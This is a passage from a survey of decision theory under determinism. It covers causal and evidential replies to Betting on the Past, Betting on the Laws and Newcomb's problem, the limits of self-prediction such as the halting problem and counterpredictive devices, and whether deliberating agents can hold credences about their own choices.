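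In Betting on the Past, the agent sets P aside when it evaluates Bet 1 and sets not-P aside when it evaluates Bet 2, so Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1. In the case with three acts, A is worth 0 and the other two are worth 10 each.

Sandgren and Williamson defend these exclusions by distinguishing true conditionals from relevant ones. They describe Simone, who is 99% sure of a proposition about the past. A bet on it would win her a car if it is true and cost her $10 if it is false. She knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet. The conditional "If the proposition is true and I were to bet, I would win a car" may well be true, but it gives her no reason to bet, because she could win only if the laws were different.

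In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent does not know which outcomes the laws exclude, so it considers all four and takes both boxes. It is less clear whether selective theory can still justify that choice. P is beyond the agent's influence, yet the theory gives it a weight of 0 for one bet and 1 for the other. Two-boxers object to the same thing when one-boxers treat the million as likelier because they take one box. Solomon's argument relies on the principle that opinions about what we cannot influence should not vary with the option we suppose. If that principle is the reason for taking both boxes, a defender of selective theory can no longer use it. In Elga's matched problem, an agent who is certain of L will not reach the two-boxer's conclusion either, since after the exclusions it compares M for raising its hand with T for keeping it down.

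Sandgren and Williamson answer that their exclusions depend on what the agent believes about the laws, not on the evidence that an act provides. They argue that pursuing an outcome the laws forbid is futile, whereas a two-boxer can get $1,001,000 without violating the laws if the predictor makes a mistake. Their motive does differ from that of evidential theory, although the numbers are the same in Betting on the Past.

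They leave open how sure an agent must be before it excludes an outcome. Suppose you are only 99% confident that P determines Bet 2 and that not-P determines Bet 1. If exclusion requires certainty, you should take Bet 1, so losing one percentage point of confidence reverses the recommendation. If high confidence is enough, you should take Bet 2, but the threshold for high confidence may be arbitrary or vague. They also consider making knowledge the standard.

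### Keeping the laws in place

Selective theory does not solve Betting on the Laws. The scientist has no idea which act L determines, so has nothing to exclude. Williamson and Sandgren propose a separate repair, which ensures that L would still have been true if the scientist had acted differently. The value of endorsing L is then the scientist's credence that L is true, and the value of denying L is the scientist's credence that it is false.

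They offer two ways to do this. One uses impossible worlds, which the philosopher Daniel Nolan has defended as part of an account of conditionals. If the past and the laws determine that the scientist endorses L, the nearest world where the scientist denies L has the same past and laws. That world is impossible, but we can still say that the denial is false there.

Allowing contradictions is risky because it also admits an impossible world where every statement is true. Williamson and Sandgren treat worlds with more impossibilities as less similar to ours, so the nearest impossible world has only one, at the moment of choice, and is otherwise as normal as possible. They also answer Schwarz, who doubted that we can assign a value to an inconsistent outcome. They give the outcome the value of whatever the agent cares about at that world, which here is a false statement in a scientific paper.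 A drawback is that the agent has to reason from an impossibility, as functional decision theory also requires.

The other way is to use only possible worlds but take the bet to be about the laws of this world. A miracle in another world does not change what is true in ours, so a denial of our laws would still have been false. But someone could stipulate that the bet is about the laws of whichever world would result from the act. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this is not a coherent decision, because the way the outcome depends on the act would depend on the act. So their repair needs a limited version of the claim that there is no decision to make.

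Either way, Betting on the Past becomes a well-defined problem in which ordinary causal theory recommends Bet 1. A simpler bet shows how serious this problem is. If you take the bet, you lose $10 if you actually take it and win $100 if you actually don't. If you decline, you get nothing either way. If q is your credence that you won't take the bet, causal theory values taking it at 100q − 10(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above 1/11. So the theory recommends the bet to people who rarely gamble, although anyone who takes it loses $10. Williamson and Sandgren accept that this refutes the standard theory, and they combine their repair with selective theory to avoid this result.

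Kment argues that even the combination fails. In Kment's example, someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40% chance of landing heads, and you do not know the result. P is again the proposition that the past and the actual laws determine that you do not raise your arm. If you raise your arm, you bet that P is true or the coin landed heads. If you don't, you bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. Winning pays $1 and losing pays nothing.

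You are certain of determinism, so if you raise your arm, P is false and you can win only through heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If you don't raise it, P is true and you win through tails, with a probability of 0.6, so you should leave your arm down. But the laws permit winning and losing with either act, so selective theory excludes no outcomes. If p is your credence in P, it values raising your arm at 0.6p + 0.4 and not raising it at 0.6p. The value for raising your arm includes wins in which you raise it while P is true. Those wins are impossible, but the theory doesn't exclude them because it treats winning as a single outcome, which is possible.

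### A mixture of evidential and causal evaluation

Kment's own theory starts from the facts that the agent's decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws. If you are certain of such a fact, the theory requires you to stay certain of it when you suppose that you take any of the options. In Betting on the Past, you are certain that the past and the laws determine that you take Bet 2 if P is true and Bet 1 if P is false. You must stay certain of this while evaluating Bet 1, so you cannot count on the $10.

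You usually do not know all the unaffected facts, so you don't know which options they permit. Kment's answer is to evaluate each option on the assumption that they do permit it. This leads to a mixture of the two familiar theories:

U(A) = q × EV(A) + (1 − q) × CV(A)

Here q is your credence that the unaffected facts determine whether you do A, given that they permit A. EV(A) is the evidential value of A if they do determine this, and CV(A) is its causal value if they do not. Someone certain of determinism should therefore follow evidential theory, and someone certain that the past leaves every option open should follow causal theory. The rule recommends Bet 2 and handles the coin correctly.

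It also recommends endorsing L in most versions of Betting on the Laws, but Kment accepts an exception. Suppose you have these credences about L and what it determines:

- 60% that L is true and determines that you deny it
- 10% that L is true and determines that you endorse it
- 30% that L is false and the laws leave both acts open

You are 70% confident of L. Endorsing L is possible only in the last two cases, and given that one of them holds, L has only a one-in-four chance of being true. Denying L is possible only in the first and last cases, and given that one of those holds, L has a one-in-three chance of being false. Kment concludes that you should deny L. This conclusion is compatible with your confidence in L because most of that confidence comes from the first case, where you cannot endorse L.

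The theory's consequences for Newcomb's problem are harder to accept. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think there is a 50% chance that the million is in the box. If you are certain that the past gives your choice a probability of 99.99% without determining it, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you become certain that the past does determine your choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000, so on this theory you should now take one box. Raising the 99.99% to any higher figure short of full determination would leave the first two values unchanged.

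Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because your credence in the million, on the assumption that one-boxing is possible, also jumps from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains the source of the jump. But anyone who doubts that the last hundredth of a percentage point should matter so much can reasonably doubt the assumption too.

### Letting the question determine what to hold fixed

McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, also gives evidential advice in some deterministic cases and causal advice in others, but for a different reason. McNamara thinks what we hold fixed in a conditional depends on the question at issue. Suppose you decline a bet on heads while an indeterministic coin is in the air, and it lands heads. "If you had accepted, you would have won" seems true because we hold the result fixed. "If I had flipped a different coin, you would have won" doesn't seem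 true, because the choice of coin is part of what causes the result, so we don't hold the result fixed.

In McNamara's theory, an agent may hold fixed the answer to a question if its choice does not causally affect the answer and every possible answer is consistent with every option. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may hold fixed how much money the opaque box contains, so it should take both boxes. In Betting on the Laws, the scientist may hold fixed whether L is true and so should endorse L.

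McNamara's version of Betting on the Past replaces P with a specific state of the distant past. The agent is nearly certain of L, and knows that L determines that it will take Bet 2 if that state occurred and Bet 1 if it did not. If the agent holds fixed whether the state occurred, Bet 1 is better by $9. If it holds fixed that L is true, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. It cannot hold both fixed, because together they would rule out one of the bets.

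McNamara's solution is to merge the questions into the most detailed question that is coarser than both. Here that question distinguishes no possibilities, so the agent holds nothing fixed beyond what it already believes. The probability of "if I took this bet, I would win" therefore equals the ordinary conditional probability of winning given that the agent takes the bet. The values are about −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2, as in evidential theory.

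Much then depends on which questions count. A one-boxer could ask whether the predictor is accurate and hold that answer fixed, which favours taking one box. McNamara replies that the predictor's accuracy is plausibly not independent of the choice, since two-boxers believe they can make the prediction wrong. Elga had already suggested that different suppositions might suit different problems, but warned that it would be hard to say which suits which, especially when one problem combines features of both kinds. McNamara's merging rule addresses that difficulty. But it drops the causal argument for Bet 1 because a second question is present, and a committed two-boxer may wonder why that question should make the past any less fixed.

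### Letting the payoffs change the agent's credences

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco accepts causal decision theory's recommendation in both of Elga's problems but rejects the assumption that the agent has the same credences in both when it acts. As the agent leans towards an act, it grows more confident that a good predictor foresaw that act, and this can change the expected utilities. Different payoffs can therefore lead the agent from the same initial credences to different final ones. Fusco assumes that an agent can have credences about its own act, which some philosophers deny.

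Fusco illustrates this with an example in which you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. You start out 75% confident that you will stay and that she predicted it. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going $3.75. As you settle on staying, its value rises towards $10.

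Different payoffs turn this into a Newcomb problem. The predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and a further $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she predicted. Going is therefore worth $5 more than staying, whatever your credence about her prediction. As you settle on going, you become nearly certain that she predicted it and that the $20 is not in your account. Your credences are the same at the start of both problems but differ by the time you act. Elga's proof uses the same a to f in both problems, so it does not apply to the credences you act on.

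One could insist that the agent faces both of Elga's problems at once. Fusco answers that we must then add the payoffs. Unless T is larger than the prize for a correct answer about L, neither act is better in every column, so two-boxers are not committed to either.

This blocks Elga's proof but does not help with Betting on the Past. Bet 1 is better by 9 at every credence in P, so changing the credence will not make causal theory recommend Bet 2. We should expect an agent that follows Fusco's theory to take Bet 1 and lose $1.

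Elga's argument about holding both the past and the laws fixed is also a problem for Fusco, because it concerns one set of credences at one time. Fusco accepts the zeros in Elga's table and the principle that supposing an act does not change the probability of anything causally independent of it. But the zeros are inconsistent with applying that principle to both H and L whenever the agent thinks L is more likely true than false, no matter where its credences have settled. Fusco holds that the practical question does not depend on whether the past or the laws would have been different. That seems right for the money in Hoboken, which depends only on a prediction. In Betting on the Laws, however, the payoff depends on L itself, so the agent needs to know whether L would still have been true if the agent had denied it.

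### Which replies keep each option consistent with a description

The one true complete description contains only one act, so no reply can evaluate two options using only universes that fit that description. But an agent that does not know which description is true can still require that each option be evaluated using only universes that, for all it knows, might be the actual one. Only some of the replies meet this weaker requirement.

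| Reply | Betting on the Past | Betting on the Laws | Uses only universes that might be actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory with small miracles | Bet 1 | May deny L | No |
| Selective theory | Bet 2 | May deny L | No, but it drops outcomes known to break the laws |
| Law-abiding theory alone | Bet 1 | Endorse L | No |
| Law-abiding and selective theory together | Bet 2 | Endorse L | No |
| Kment | Bet 2 | Endorse L, with exceptions | Yes |
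| McNamara | Bet 2 | Endorse L | Yes |
| Fusco | Bet 1 | Endorse L, according to Fusco | No |

Suppose the agent is certain of L and considers only universes that might be actual. In Elga's table, every universe where L is false then drops out, so b, c, d and f are all 0, and a and e are both 1. Raising the hand is worth M, and keeping it down is worth T. Since M is the larger sum, the agent should raise its hand, which is equivalent to taking one box. A causal theorist who wants to recommend two-boxing here has to give weight to a universe that the agent knows is not actual. Kment's and McNamara's theories give up two-boxing in this problem. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, McNamara still recommends taking both boxes, even to an agent certain of determinism, but Kment recommends one box to anyone who is certain that the past and the laws determine the choice, even if the predictor can be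 wrong.

Even their theories depend on the agent's ignorance of what it will do. Kment's rule evaluates each bet on the assumption that the past permits it. An agent that had already worked out that the past determines Bet 2 would have credence 0 that the past permits Bet 1, so the rule would not assign Bet 1 a value.

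## Whether an agent can compute its action before choosing it

Kment's rule fails for an agent that already knows which bet the past determines. Whether an agent can know this before it chooses is a separate question, and writers who answer no make different claims. Some mean that no general method predicts every agent. Others mean that a given agent cannot finish predicting itself before it has to act, or that an agent that learned of a prediction would do something else. The three claims need different arguments, and none implies that the action is undetermined.

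### Why no program can predict every program

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and almost the same argument rules out a universal predictor of decisions. Suppose that a program predict(p, x) always stops and correctly reports what any program p outputs on input x, or reports that p never stops. Then we could write this:

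```
def contrary(x):
    if predict(x, x) == 5:
        return 10
    else:
        return 5
```

The input x is the code of some program. The function contrary finds out what that program would output if it received its own code as input, and then outputs something else. Now give contrary its own code:

1. It runs predict(contrary, contrary), which has to report what contrary(contrary) outputs.
2. If the report is 5, contrary(contrary) returns 10, so the report is wrong.
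3. If the report is 10, or that the program never stops, contrary(contrary) returns 5, so the report is wrong again.

Everything in contrary except predict is ordinary code, so predict cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's code, the cells where a program receives its own code lie on the diagonal. Contrary differs from each row in that row's diagonal cell. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) interprets a program of this kind as an agent that reacts to a prediction about itself by making it false.

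Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the argument to any "decider" whose decision-making a computer could simulate, from a program to a dog choosing between fight and flight. Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers the case where failing to answer by the deadline counts as a no. A predictor can then always succeed by simulating the decider until the deadline, but any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider does. If a method could predict every decider before its deadline, a decider could run that method on itself and reverse the answer. Ignoring the time the reversal takes, the decider would still meet its deadline, and the method's prediction would be wrong.

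By the theorem, any method that can predict every decider's decision is slow for some deciders. Lloyd goes too far in concluding that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. For example, a program that counts to a billion and then returns 10 takes a long time to run, but anyone can predict its output by reading its last line. Lloyd acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that some deciders are always predictable.

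Every predictor fails on some program, and *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) cites a general result to this effect. This does not imply that some program defeats every predictor. If a fallible version of `predict` returns 5 in the case above, `contrary(contrary)` returns 10, and a different predictor can discover this by running the code. The 5-or-10 program is even easier to predict. So the diagonal argument does not settle whether any particular agent can predict itself.

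### Why an agent cannot simulate its whole run

The most obvious way for an agent to predict itself is to run its own code and look at the result:

```
def agent():
    forecast = run(agent)
    return choose(forecast)
```

The first line of the body starts a copy of the agent. The copy's first line starts another copy, and so on. No copy ever reaches the second line, so this agent never acts.

An agent cannot simulate its entire run step by step and then use the result to choose its action, however well it is programmed. Suppose the agent acts after n steps. A simulation takes at least one step for each step it reproduces, so simulating the entire run takes at least n steps. Using the result takes at least one more, so the run would be longer than n steps, a contradiction. An agent can still simulate part of its run, or something else. The 5-or-10 program simulates the universe with a fixed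 number in place of its own output, so it never has to simulate itself.

An agent might also be able to predict its decision without following every step of its deliberation, just as astronomers predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram suspects that human decisions allow no such shortcut, a property he calls computational irreducibility. According to Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Wolfram gave no exact definition of this property, and it is unclear how many functions satisfy a definition that other researchers proposed later. Krumm and Müller conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the outputs of every other machine must, for most machines, use some form of step-by-step simulation, even if it has unlimited time. They have not proved this, and it would allow exceptions even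 if it were true, so we cannot yet assume that an agent has no shortcut to its own decision.

### Why a search misses the proof that traces it

An agent can search for a proof of what it will output instead of simulating itself. If the agent eventually stops, at least one such proof exists, because listing the program's states from start to finish proves what it outputs. Each state follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, so a run of n steps gives a proof of roughly n lines. For example, suppose a program sets a counter to 2, subtracts 1 until the counter reaches 0, and returns 10. The proof lists the counter values 2, 1 and 0, followed by the output 10.

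Any proof system that can describe the steps of a computation can prove the output of every program that stops, including agents that know their own source code. Vladimir_Nesov (2012) points out in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that the actual decision of such an agent is provable, and the best we can hope for is that the agent acts before it finds the proof.

The agent will certainly act before it finds the proof that traces its own run, because that run includes the search for proofs. Suppose the agent's proof system uses only two symbols, and the agent checks every string of up to 20 symbols to see whether it is a useful proof. There are 2,097,150 such strings, so the agent's run has more than two million steps, and the proof that traces it has more than two million lines, which is far too long for a search that stops at 20 symbols. Raising the limit to 21 symbols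 roughly doubles both the number of strings and the length of the tracing proof.

Searching for a proof in a cleverer order would not help either, because reading each line takes the agent at least one step. If a proof has a line for every step of the agent's own run, the agent cannot finish reading it before it acts.

But there may be a much shorter proof that does not trace the run. If the agent's code ends by returning 10 whatever the search has found, a proof a few lines long can skip the search. A less trivial proof might use a general fact about the agent, such as that it always takes the option with the highest payoff it has proved, together with a proof of which payoffs it will find. An agent could find such a proof early in its search. Vladimir_Nesov thinks that agents normally won't predict their own decisions, but that it is unclear how to build one that provably doesn't. One proposed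 safeguard is the chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action that its own proof system proves it will not take.

### Predictors outside the agent

The limit on self-simulation does not apply to an observer with more computing power. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that Alice needs only a bit more computing power than Bob to predict him. She can seal her prediction in an envelope that he opens after acting, or encrypt it and give him the key later. Bob can then check the prediction, though he could not have used it while choosing. In the comments on Vladimir_Nesov's post, Wei Dai notes that the length of a proof by simulation is proportional to the running time of the program it is about. An agent that checks enough proofs will therefore find the one about a weaker program's output, even though it cannot find the corresponding proof about itself.

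Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John Smith, who chooses each morning from thousands of possible breakfasts. One evening, researchers scan his apartment and brain, start a simulation, and lock the computer in a safe. The simulation may finish before breakfast or long after. Either way, it derives his choice from the evening's data, so Krumm and Müller think its speed makes no difference to whether John's choice was free. They think it matters more whether the simulation contains a counterpart of the thoughts that led to his choice.

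Speed matters in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has to fill the opaque box before the agent chooses. It also matters to an agent that wants to use a forecast of its own action, since the agent needs the forecast before it chooses.

### Devices that defy predictions

Lloyd argues that we feel free because we cannot work out our decisions ahead of time. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, replies that computing power is irrelevant, because even if you could finish simulating your decision early, you could respond to the prediction by doing something else.

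Ismael illustrates this with a box that has a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. This counterpredictive device would be easy to build. Suppose that Laplace's intelligence is part of the same deterministic universe as the box and has to feed its prediction to the box. Since it knows the laws and an earlier state of the universe, it should be able to predict the colour correctly, but the box will make any prediction it receives false. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

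If p is the colour the intelligence feeds in and a is the colour the box flashes, the wiring guarantees that a differs from p, while a correct prediction requires a to equal p. There is no fixed point, meaning a prediction that remains correct once the agent has taken it into account. More knowledge or a faster computer would not create one. (Reflective oracles, which are idealised predictors that programs can consult about themselves, get around the problem by answering some questions at random.)

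The box is still deterministic. Suppose the intelligence finds no correct answer and feeds in "green" by default. The box then flashes red, and the laws and the earlier state entail both the input and the flash. An observer who fed nothing into the box could have predicted the red light, and the intelligence itself could expect red while feeding in "green". Determinism guarantees that a correct description of the box's behaviour exists, but that description may not stay correct if someone feeds it to the box.

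Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that this is not strictly a paradox. The intelligence cannot predict the colour correctly if the box receives that prediction and works properly. Dorst still asks what stops an intelligence inside the universe from knowing enough. Ismael answers that it cannot know the total state of the universe. The past events it has listed, however many, determine the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and no one inside the universe can establish that. Dorst prefers the view that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. On this view, the laws depend partly on what the box will do, so the intelligence cannot know them all beforehand.

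These explanations are about perfect predictors, but ordinary predictors also fail when their prediction is fed into the box. An engineer who knows only the wiring can predict the colour whenever someone else supplies the input, but not when the input is the engineer's own prediction.

Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* replaces the box with a rebel called Bob. A machine predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy if they don't see its predictions. When Bob sees its predictions, he refuses to do anything the machine gives a probability of at least 50%, and does anything it gives a lower probability. He can therefore defy the machine even if it gives probabilities instead of definite predictions. Askell points out that three assumptions cannot all be true: that some process always predicts correctly, that another process always defies the predictions it receives, and that someone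 can run the two together.

Askell concludes that "deliberation limits prediction". If agents are free to choose, we cannot always predict what they do, even if we have full information about them and their situation and they choose without randomness. This is weaker than the view that deliberating agents can never assign probabilities to their own options. But deliberation does not seem to be the source of the limit. Ismael's box does not deliberate, and someone who knows what the machine has shown Bob can predict him easily, as long as Bob doesn't see this second prediction. Askell notes that in these cases the prediction affects what it predicts, and doubts that the result should worry us much.

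### Agents that work out the prediction for themselves

Alice's sealed envelope works because Bob cannot find out what is inside. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that some agents can defeat even a secret prediction. Scriven's agent wants to falsify any prediction of its choice, has all the predictor's information, and can work out what that information implies before choosing. Suppose the information implies that the agent will turn left. The agent works this out and turns right, so some of the information was false. If all of the information is true, it cannot imply any particular choice, so the predictor cannot infer the agent's choice from it.

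Scriven meant this to refute the idea that every deterministic system is predictable in principle. He did not think it refutes determinism, which he took to require only that we could explain the choice afterwards.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument assumes, without stating it, that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the agent will do, including the agent's own calculations, and the agent has to duplicate the predictor's calculations, so how much work each needs to do depends on how much the other does.

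Suppose that, to compute the other's output, the predictor and the agent each need more steps than the other has. If the predictor has 1,000 steps and the agent has 900, only the predictor finishes, so the agent never learns the prediction and cannot defy it. If the agent has 1,100 steps instead, the predictor does not finish and has to guess. However many steps one has, the other could have more, but no pair of numbers lets both finish.

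Scriven could instead let the agent take as long as it needs. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then do the same. Neither would ever finish unless Scriven's premise is true after all, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that an endless calculation is possible even in principle.

The reply to Scriven seems right. Scriven wanted an agent that no predictor could predict, but his argument establishes only that every predictor could meet an agent it cannot predict. The reply does not help a predictor that has to reveal its answer, because Ismael's box reacts to the answer without calculating anything. It does fit self-prediction, which Scriven mentions only briefly. If the predictor and the agent are the same program, neither can have more steps than the other, which is the same limit that applies to self-simulation.

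### Whether failed self-prediction refutes determinism

The philosopher Karl Popper and Donald MacKay, who wrote about choice in a mechanistic universe, had already argued for limits on prediction. Scriven describes Popper's arguments as concerning the limits of computers and MacKay's as concerning the limits of belief. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes both. In 1950 Popper argued that once a system obtains information about its predictor, the system's behaviour depends on what the predictor does. The predictor then has to predict itself, which Popper thought impossible. In 1967 MacKay imagined that the brain works as mechanically as a clock and that a computer could calculate its future without disturbing it. Learning the result would change the person's brain, so a prediction calculated from its earlier state might no longer be correct.

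MacKay's argument is sound but limited, because a change in the brain does not have to change the action. Takács describes a diner who orders something else because a friend predicted paella. A diner with no wish to prove the friend wrong can hear the same prediction and still order paella.

Takács (2025) uses these arguments to claim that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself. In the main example, Peter reads predictions of his own decisions from a monitor. Suppose the laws of nature, L, and the state of Peter's brain, S, together entail that he will make decision P. When he reads this prediction, his brain changes to a new state, S′, and L and S′ entail a different decision, P′. If he then learns of P′, his brain changes again. Takács concludes that Peter can never know in advance what he will decide.

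Takács's conclusion about determinism depends on defining scientific determinism as the view that every event is predictable in principle, so that a single unpredictable event refutes it. Determinism in the usual sense does not require predictability. Takács's argument assumes determinism in this usual sense, because L and S′ entail Peter's new decision P′.

The description of Peter's situation is also incomplete. S is the state of his brain before he looks at the monitor, and the original calculation leaves out the effect of looking. A complete description would include the monitor and everything that leads Peter to read it, so it would entail what he decides afterwards. If Peter always defies the monitor, no prediction it displays will be correct, just as no input to Ismael's box is correct. His decision is still determined, and someone who keeps the prediction from him could know what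 he will decide.

Takács is right that reading a prediction can make it obsolete, but wrong to conclude that Peter can never predict himself. If Peter intends to have tea, and seeing "tea" on the monitor doesn't put him off, the prediction will be correct. Takács also appeals to the halting problem to argue that no deterministic system can be predicted. Turing's proof rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out predicting the 5-or-10 program by hand.

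### Decisions as predictions that make themselves true

Ismael's *The Open Universe* traces these difficulties to the fact that whoever describes the universe is part of it. Suppose we build a computer to answer any question about physical fact, and ask it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and vice versa. The question is about an ordinary physical event, and any other computer could answer it truthfully. We cannot contain the problem by refusing to count this one fact as true or false, because many other facts depend on the answer, such as what a camera may record or what people may say about the display.

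If we ask the computer which word it is about to display, the problem disappears, because whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael (2019) compares decisions to such answers. When you ask yourself what you will decide, settling on an answer makes it true. Since evidence does not determine your answer, you can choose the one whose consequences you prefer.

This works better for decisions than for actions, since someone can decide to get up at six and then stay in bed. Ismael therefore recommends treating your decision as a free variable and basing your expectations about your action on what you decide, allowing for weakness of will. An agent that does this knows its decision without simulating itself or searching for a proof, but only after making it.

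## Whether a deliberating agent can have beliefs about its own choice

If an agent learns its decision by making it, it is unclear what the agent may believe about the decision beforehand. Several philosophers think it should have no opinion at all. Isaac Levi, one of the main defenders of this thesis, gave it its usual name, "deliberation crowds out prediction." The thesis does not depend on limits of computing power, so it would apply even to an agent that had an accurate forecast of its decision before making it.

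Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis that it does. In the weak version, an agent choosing among options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. In the strong version, the agent does not give them probabilities at all. If you are choosing between red and white wine, the weak version allows you to be 70% confident that you will order red, but not certain. The strong version doesn't allow even 70% confidence. Both versions apply only to your own beliefs about the choice you are making now. The waiter may be 70% confident that you will order red, and you may be 70% confident that you will order red next Tuesday.

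The strong thesis also affects beliefs about other things. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, considers someone choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, whose wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If his credence that she will be worried is 0.3, his credence that he will go to Iraq must also be 0.3, so the strong thesis forbids both. For looser connections, Rabinowicz gives a formula that recovers the probability of an act A from that of an event E:

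P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the probability that the opaque box contains the million is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. An agent whose credence that the million is there is 0.5 must then also have a credence of 0.5 that they will take one box. So if the strong thesis is true, an agent can't have a credence about what is in the opaque box while deciding whether to take it alone.

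### Betting on your own act

A traditional way to measure belief is to offer bets. If 70 cents is a fair price to you for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, your betting rate for rain is 0.7, and so is your credence. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn used this connection to argue for the strong thesis:

1. A credence in a proposition is a betting rate for it.
2. A deliberating agent has no meaningful betting rate for its own act, because a bet on the act changes the agent's reasons for doing it.
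3. Therefore a deliberating agent has no credence about its own act.

Suppose white wine is worth $4 more to you than red. Someone offers you a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if you order red. You should accept and order red, because the $5 gain is more than the $4 you lose by not having white. Now suppose the bet costs $4 and pays $6. The gain is only $2, so you should refuse the bet and order white. The price is two thirds of the payoff in both cases, so a person with a fixed betting rate would treat the two bets alike. Your answers depend instead on the size of the gain, so no one can infer from them how likely you thought you were to order red.

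Levi's version of the argument does produce a betting rate. Suppose act A is worth 10 to you and act B is worth 6, and you can pay 99 for a bet that returns 100 if you do A.

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 11 | 10 |
| Do B | −93 | 6 |

At every price below 100, the best combination is to take the bet and do A. Even at 100, you break even on the bet if you do A. Your betting rate for A is therefore 1. If betting rates are credences, you are already certain that you will do A.

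Rabinowicz objects that the table supports taking the bet only in combination with A. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but should not accelerate if they might not swerve. Similarly, it would be rash to pay 99 for the bet if you might not do A. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that this doubt does not arise in the example, because the agent controls both the bet and the act, and so can choose the combination and be sure of carrying it out. An agent unsure whether it will do A is treating A as something to predict, and is no longer deliberating about it.

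Levi's reply seems right about an agent that chooses the bet and the act together. But the betting rate of 1 then comes from the agent's control over the act, so it is a poor measure of what the agent believed before the offer. Levi agrees that the rate does not reveal a degree of belief in this situation. The argument applies only if betting rates are identified with degrees of belief.

Rabinowicz and Hájek both reject the identification of credences with betting dispositions. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident after accepting a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, because the bet would keep him awake. Yet he surely had a credence about falling asleep before anyone offered him the bet.

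Rabinowicz concedes that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rate for its options, but describes another arrangement that could reveal its credences. You promise either to buy or to sell a bet that you will do A, at a stated price, and the other party decides which. Suppose the bet pays $10 and your credence that you will do A is 0.6. At a price of $6, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At $7 you would expect to lose $1 by buying, and at $5 you would expect to lose $1 by selling. If you have no idea which side you will have to take, and you judge the promise by its worse side, you will accept only the price of $6. The promise then gives you no extra reason to do A or avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, so the arrangement is hardly a practical way to measure credences. But it shows that a credence about one's own act can be connected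 to betting without being an ordinary betting rate.

### Whether the credences have any use

Spohn also gave a simpler argument, which does not mention bets:

1. Decision theory should attribute a credence to an agent only if the credence plays a role in choosing.
2. The agent chooses by comparing the values of its options, and the value of an option does not depend on how likely the agent is to take it.
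3. Therefore decision theory should not attribute credences about options to a deliberating agent.

Levi accepts a version of this. He thinks an agent can have such credences without contradicting itself, but that they are useless for deliberation.

Agents could have beliefs about their own choices even if those beliefs were useless. Hájek borrows a comparison from the philosopher Edward Elliott. When your choice has no effect on the weather, standard decision theory doesn't use how much you want it to be sunny, but you may still have a preference. Rabinowicz adds that your evidence about what you will do does not disappear when you start deliberating, and there is no reason to give up the credence based on it if that credence does no harm.

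These credences may also be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that we can save time by thinking less about options that look unattractive and that we are unlikely to take. Hájek points to game theory, where some accounts of rational play assume that players know the probability of every player's possible moves, including their own. One of these accounts allows for a "trembling hand", a small probability that a player will make an unintended move.

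Credences about your own act matter more in the puzzle Death in Damascus. You want to avoid Death, who has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting in the predicted city. As you lean towards Damascus, you become more confident that Death is there, so causal decision theory favours Aleppo, and the reverse happens as you lean towards Aleppo. Your credence about your own act therefore affects your credence about the prediction, which in turn affects the values of the options. This contradicts Spohn's second premise.

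Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly revises its credences about what it will do. The agent uses its current credences to calculate the expected utility of each option, raises its credence in any option that is better than its present state of indecision, and then recalculates. Suppose Death's predictions are always correct and your credence that you will go to Damascus is x. Under causal decision theory, your chance of surviving is 1 − x in Damascus and x in Aleppo. These are equal when x is 0.5, so the process can settle there. Fusco's treatment of the bus to Secaucus also requires the agent to have credences about its own choice. More recently, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studied models like Skyrms's in Newcomb's problem and argued that suitable deliberation can break the correlation between the agent's act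 and the prediction.

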